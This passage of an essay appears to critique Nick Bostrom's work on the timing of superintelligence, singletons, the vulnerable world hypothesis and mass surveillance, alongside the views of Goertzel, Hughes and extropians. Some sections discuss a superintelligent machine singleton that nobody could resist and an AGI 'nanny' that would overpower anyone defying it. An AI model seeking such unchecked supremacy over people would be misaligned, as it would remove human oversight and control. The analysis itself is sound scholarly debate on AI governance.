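The error matters most for short delays. If a risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it drops two percentage points in the first year. At Bostrom's death rate, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile, so waiting is barely justified and the best delay is eight months. At the actual death rate of about 0.75%, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only about half a point. The same formula then gives a best delay of about 11 years, or somewhat less allowing for the ageing of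 today's population.

Other assumptions also change the answer. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching now is best in the basic model. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again, and if extra years gradually lose value, the best delay is 4.4 years. In this case the changes overturn Bostrom's basic result, although he writes that such changes do not. He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

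The paper's practical advice comes from a more elaborate version, in which researchers learn most about safety once they have a finished system to study. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, which would nearly halve it. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. It can also be worth hurrying to reach that stage, so Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where developers would by default have a system ready in ten years and the starting risk is 20%, the best policy is to launch it 8.7 years earlier.

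Bostrom assumed these rates and did not measure them. If a finished superintelligence is too dangerous to study, or if researchers learn little from studying it, there is much less reason to hurry towards one. He also notes that the leading companies are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so a company acting alone might not be able to pause for long enough.

Safety tests would help because developers could launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In the scenario where risk falls most, the tests Bostrom modelled lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. His tests are too crude to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

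### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

Most of the thinking in Bostrom's 2026 paper is old, although Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (February 2026) called it "a striking evolution in his thinking". *Astronomical Waste* had already concluded that people who care only about the living must balance speed against safety, and in 2002 Bostrom had wanted superintelligence to arrive early. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) also discussed whether to speed up or slow down its development. The 2026 paper contains no new argument about future generations, so his conclusion for total utilitarians is unchanged.

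Readers on LessWrong objected that Bostrom had chosen a strange moral view to develop at such length. Oliver Habryka compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to live and don't care whether they kill others. He added that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people care about more than their own years of life, and may want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He also thought governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they count all possible future people equally.

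His reply is fair, since philosophers often examine one consideration at a time. But Habryka is right that Bostrom states some of his conclusions without that condition. For example, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", even though a patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life. A failed superintelligence would also kill people who had refused the risk.

One commenter tested the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy was still about 1,000 years. The commenter also noted that the simplest version of the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple version shows only what raises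 life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

Bostrom's 2026 paper fits badly with his statement in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that people must avoid existential disaster "at any cost". One version of the paper's model allows for discounting, a better life after the launch and the declining value of extra years. In that version, a risk that starts at 99% and falls by a tenth each year leads to a launch when the risk is still about 22%. Bostrom has not said he would accept such a risk after taking future generations into account. He had planned to include that analysis in the paper but left it for future work that he says "might never get done".

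## Who should control dangerous technologies

Bostrom's advice about when to launch a superintelligence assumes someone can make every developer wait. Transhumanists have never agreed on who that should be. Bostrom looked to states acting together, and perhaps eventually to an authority above them. Many extropians wanted to escape states altogether, while James Hughes wanted democratic governments to regulate new technology and share its benefits fairly.

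### When one country can endanger the rest

As Bostrom argued in 2002, people have a reason to leave the work of reducing existential risk to others, and governments have the same reason to leave it to other governments. Bostrom imagined most countries banning a destructive form of nanotechnology while a few less scrupulous ones carried on with it. The countries with bans would be little safer. They could try to pay the others to stop, but any country could hold out for more money, so a treaty might fail even if it would benefit everyone.

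Bostrom concluded in the published paper that respect for national sovereignty "is not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. In his main example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Designs for deadly replicators may already be on the internet, a reliable defence is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom wanted states to limit and monitor the use of assemblers, but not ban them, until a defence was ready. They would first try to persuade any country that refused to join, and if that failed, threaten or use force.

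Bostrom thought that if a state decided to go ahead with a dangerous technology without regulation, other states should treat the decision as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought they should use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom would be blameless. He wanted democracies to discuss such cases in advance, since the first public demonstration of the danger might kill everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres in a country that breaks an AI treaty follows the same reasoning.

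The argument is hard to reject in the case Bostrom describes, because he stipulates that inaction would probably lead to extinction. Real governments rarely know that much about a threat. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A powerful state could also use existential risk as a pretext for an attack, and a weaker state that feared one would have a reason to hide its research.

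### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) developed an idea he had introduced briefly three years earlier. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over such things as taxation and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. It might also have no government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they could act as one agency. A moral code might have the same effect if its followers had to favour one another, since outsiders would then gain by adopting it. A machine singleton might enforce a few security rules and otherwise go unnoticed.

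Any singleton could solve problems of global coordination. Bostrom thought it could prevent arms races and stop one group with a decisive technological lead from taking everything. It could also prevent a race to colonise space in which, according to Robin Hanson's model, competitors would burn up the resources they were racing to reach. It could steer evolution away from the loss of play and affection that Bostrom feared.

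The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly governed country may lose people to emigration or fall behind its rivals, and reformers there can point to neighbours who do better. A bad singleton would have no such neighbours, and with good enough surveillance or mind control it might last for ever. Even a democratic singleton would have to be able to stop any part of the world from becoming a serious rival, so its citizens might vote out their leaders but could not set up an independent power elsewhere.

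Bostrom said singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that one would more likely than not form eventually. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is weaker evidence than he suggested, because large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires dissolved.

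### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put back a ball it has drawn.

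Bostrom illustrates the danger by changing one fact about nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone could have made one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had closed its physics departments, the banned physicists would have started guessing why. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, with house searches and summary executions.

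The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in that condition because it has these features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing acts that almost everyone opposes.
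- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

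Bostrom distinguishes several ways a black ball technology could lead to disaster, and they call for different remedies. Not all of these dangers involve weapons that individuals can use.

| What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by using a technology destructively | Nuclear weapons that allow a safe first strike | Global governance |
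| Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | A climate far more sensitive to emissions | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| Careful people set off a disaster by accident | A physics experiment with an unknown danger | More caution before anyone goes ahead |

Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could force the leading state or company to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

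### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers milder measures first. Slowing the most dangerous research could allow time to develop a defence, but would not help if none ever became possible. Secrecy fails when someone else can make the same discovery, and punishment does not deter a person who is willing to die.

Changing people's motives would also do little against weapons that individuals can use. Suppose 8,000 people in the world want to destroy civilisation, and the number needed to do it could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is about 98%. If education or better psychiatric care halved their number, the chance would still be 90%. This drop is close to Bostrom's estimate that halving the group might lower the risk by 5% or 10%.

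He therefore turns to preventive policing. He thinks more than one person in a million might belong to this group. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. If each could destroy the world and tried to, even a system that stopped 99.99% of attempts would have about a 55% chance of failing at least once.

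To show what such policing might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

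Policing dangerous technologies in most countries would not be enough, because if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country without adequate controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is well governed in every other way and refuses such controls only because its constitution protects privacy. Strong global governance would compel it to cooperate. He adds that a single superpower would be enough to do this if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

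Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear threat may leave too little time to build a surveillance system, which would take years. A scientific paper might reveal an easy method of mass destruction with only days or hours of warning. States could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need.

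Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He would begin with modest steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored firms may synthesise DNA for others.

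Still, the paper fits poorly with his earlier work. In the terms he used in 2002, an event that killed 15% of humanity would be endurable if people could recover from it, whereas permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential disaster. Suppose the surveillance system removed a 20% chance of devastation but added a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. Under Maxipok, people should reject it unless devastation had more than a one in 20 chance of permanently ruining humanity's future. He mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis that covers only existential catastrophes, and that version would better support the system.

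His safeguards would also be hard to enforce. If every country must have the system, dictatorships must have it too, and their rulers would gain most by breaking the rule about independent permission. A world authority strong enough to enforce that rule would itself need someone to restrain it.

### Exit from the state

The extropians' ideal of settling beyond the reach of states was almost the opposite. Bell and Taillandier recount that Max More, in his 1991 essay "Order Without Orderers", called space a far better "framework for utopia" than Earth. The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a world of many communities that people could freely join or leave.

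Under Bostrom's definition, even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth. He expects cryptography, which many extropians valued as protection from the state, to make some kinds of singleton harder to create.

Extropians have a good argument here, and part of it comes from Bostrom, who says that people under a bad singleton would lose the ability to leave a bad society and compare it with others. Independent settlements could also survive a disaster elsewhere. A plague on Earth might never reach a colony on Mars, and a dictator on Earth might not be able to rule one.

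But leaving protects people only from dangers that cannot follow them, and a hostile superintelligence could build spacecraft. The people who stay behind also deserve protection. A floating community that let its members experiment freely with viruses would put billions of others at risk without their consent, which extropians would ordinarily regard as a violation of those people's rights. Extropian principles therefore allow some outside control of such research, though extropians would dispute how much evidence of danger an outsider needs before intervening.

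### Goertzel and the vanguard

Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist and AI researcher, also distrusted central control but did not want to leave. He was building artificial general intelligence through OpenCog, an open-source project whose code anyone could read and change. He and Bostrom had organised a conference on artificial general intelligence at Oxford in 2012. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) attacked "Friendly AI vanguardism", his term for the belief that making a superintelligence safe is so hard that only a small group of exceptionally rational people can be trusted to do it.

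Goertzel found that people around Yudkowsky's institute stated this belief openly, while Bostrom expressed it more discreetly. In the book, Bostrom writes that an international project to build a safe superintelligence would need very tight control, and that its scientists might have to live in isolation with one monitored channel to the outside world. He adds that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project that employed a single scientist. Goertzel also quotes Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, who called government-enforced restriction of AI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny". Tsegaye expected that whoever had guns and money would control the few, and that AI would end up destroying most people on their behalf.

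The criticism is partly unfair to Bostrom. In his remark about a single scientist, he distinguished how many people do the work from how many decide its aims, and he wanted the second group to be very large. But Tsegaye's worry remains valid, because a United Nations vote would give ordinary people little protection if only a few isolated experts understood the machine and one powerful state guarded the building.

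Goertzel preferred open development because it would draw on the technical and moral insight of the whole world and might produce many AIs that would balance one another. He admitted that people with bad aims could copy the code and use it to build killer robots. That is a serious weakness if Bostrom is right about black balls, because open code spreads easily and is hard to withdraw.

Goertzel also doubted that governments could regulate AI at all. Controlling nuclear weapons had already strained the political system, even though they need special materials and have few commercial uses. He thought stopping all dangerous technology would take a global police state, which would probably fail anyway. He correctly observed that large companies, not a protected elite under the United Nations, were driving progress. This weakens his case against Bostrom's particular plan, but not his general complaint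 about vanguards, because a few private laboratories can also be an unelected vanguard.

Goertzel's own remedy was surprisingly close to Bostrom's. He proposed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would protect humanity from its own technology while more advanced AI emerged gradually. He conceded that it would be "a kind of 'police state'", though he hoped it would be compassionate and would end material scarcity. The nanny would have to overpower anyone who defied it, which would make it a temporary singleton. He did not explain how a world of many balanced AIs would produce one with that much power, or who could make it step down.

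### Hughes and public regulation

James Hughes proposed a third course in a 2002 strategy paper for the movement. According to Gleiberman, he urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must ensure the technologies are "safe, effective, and equitably distributed". He expected this to win public support and help transhumanists answer the opponents he called "bio-luddites".

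Gleiberman treats the paper as a plan for rebranding, and it does contain advice about public relations. But Hughes also asked transhumanists to accept real constraints. A movement that only wanted a better image could have talked about safety without agreeing that officials might refuse to license a treatment or that taxpayers should help poor people obtain one. Hughes developed this position in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and it became known as democratic transhumanism. He later defended a similar left-wing futurism against the critics who coined the term TESCREAL.

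Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2004, the year before Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bell and Taillandier describe the IEET as a think tank for a broadly liberal democratic transhumanism. Goertzel's review appeared in the IEET's journal, which had earlier published Bostrom's 2002 paper.

Bostrom and Hughes held fairly similar views on human enhancement. Bostrom thought that individuals should generally be free to enhance themselves, but that a libertarian approach suited reproduction less well than other areas. He wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones.

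Democratic regulation suits gene therapies and drugs because regulators can test them and withdraw harmful ones. It is less suited to a danger that a foreign laboratory could release on everyone. A national regulator has no power over that laboratory, so Hughes's approach needs international agreements as much as Bostrom's does. However, Hughes's concern with fair access could make such agreements easier to reach. A country that expects to share in the benefits of superintelligence has less reason to race to build it, and citizens are more likely to accept limits on a technology if they do not suspect the rich of keeping it for themselves.

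Hughes also warned people who studied catastrophe about their own biases. In a chapter for Bostrom's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that millennialism, the ancient expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfect one will replace it, can bias people's judgement towards both doom and salvation. Transhumanists are prone to both biases because many of them expect the same machine either to kill everyone or to abolish death. Hughes thought such beliefs could also be useful, since they can move slow institutions to act.

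The warning matters for deciding who should have control, because people who believe the end is near may grant emergency powers they would otherwise refuse, and people who expect a machine to save them may see little point in political reform. But a danger can be real even when people's thinking about it follows a familiar pattern. Hughes's chapter gives readers a reason to check the arguments for a High-tech Panopticon especially carefully, but they would still need to find a fault in those arguments to reject them.

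### How radical Bostrom's politics are

Bell and Taillandier think Bostrom's politics are conservative in effect. On their reading, he confined revolutionary change to technology and wanted to tame it by strengthening existing institutions. Haldane and Bernal hoped to overcome capitalism and the system of competing states, and many extropians wanted to dissolve the state, but Bostrom did not set out to abolish any of these. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay on transhumanists' visions of the posthuman, also includes conservative visions alongside libertarian and liberal ones, and discusses reducing existential risk as a way to preserve intelligence and civilisation.

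The best evidence for this reading is a 2020 paper on public policy and superintelligent AI by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. They argued that people who dislike large shifts in wealth and power should want continuity. Bell and Taillandier take this to mean that keeping the present balance of power could make the arrival of superintelligence more stable, and that redistribution could follow. Bostrom's practical advice in 2019 was similarly modest, since checks on laboratory staff would do little to change the world order.

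The singleton fits this reading badly. The present international order consists of states that recognise no superior, and a singleton would by definition end that. Bostrom had also been willing since 2002 to override sovereignty by force, and in 2019 he described a global authority that could compel a democracy to monitor its citizens even if its constitution forbade this. Bell and Taillandier write that the singleton suggests a return to the idea of world government. But they also describe it as strengthening existing global policy mechanisms, which is too mild for an agency that could defeat any challenge to its supremacy.

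Bell and Taillandier could reply that the singleton would change less than it seems. If the United States or China became one, the same people might own the same companies and live under much the same laws. Bostrom specifies what a singleton must be able to do, but not who should own what under it. He also presents it mainly as a forecast, whereas Haldane and Bernal were campaigning for socialism. Bell and Taillandier are therefore right that he offers no programme for changing the economy, and right about most of the steps he recommends for the near future. But they understate how far his answer to existential risk would change relations between states, because under a singleton no country could refuse a decision it considered vital to its survival.
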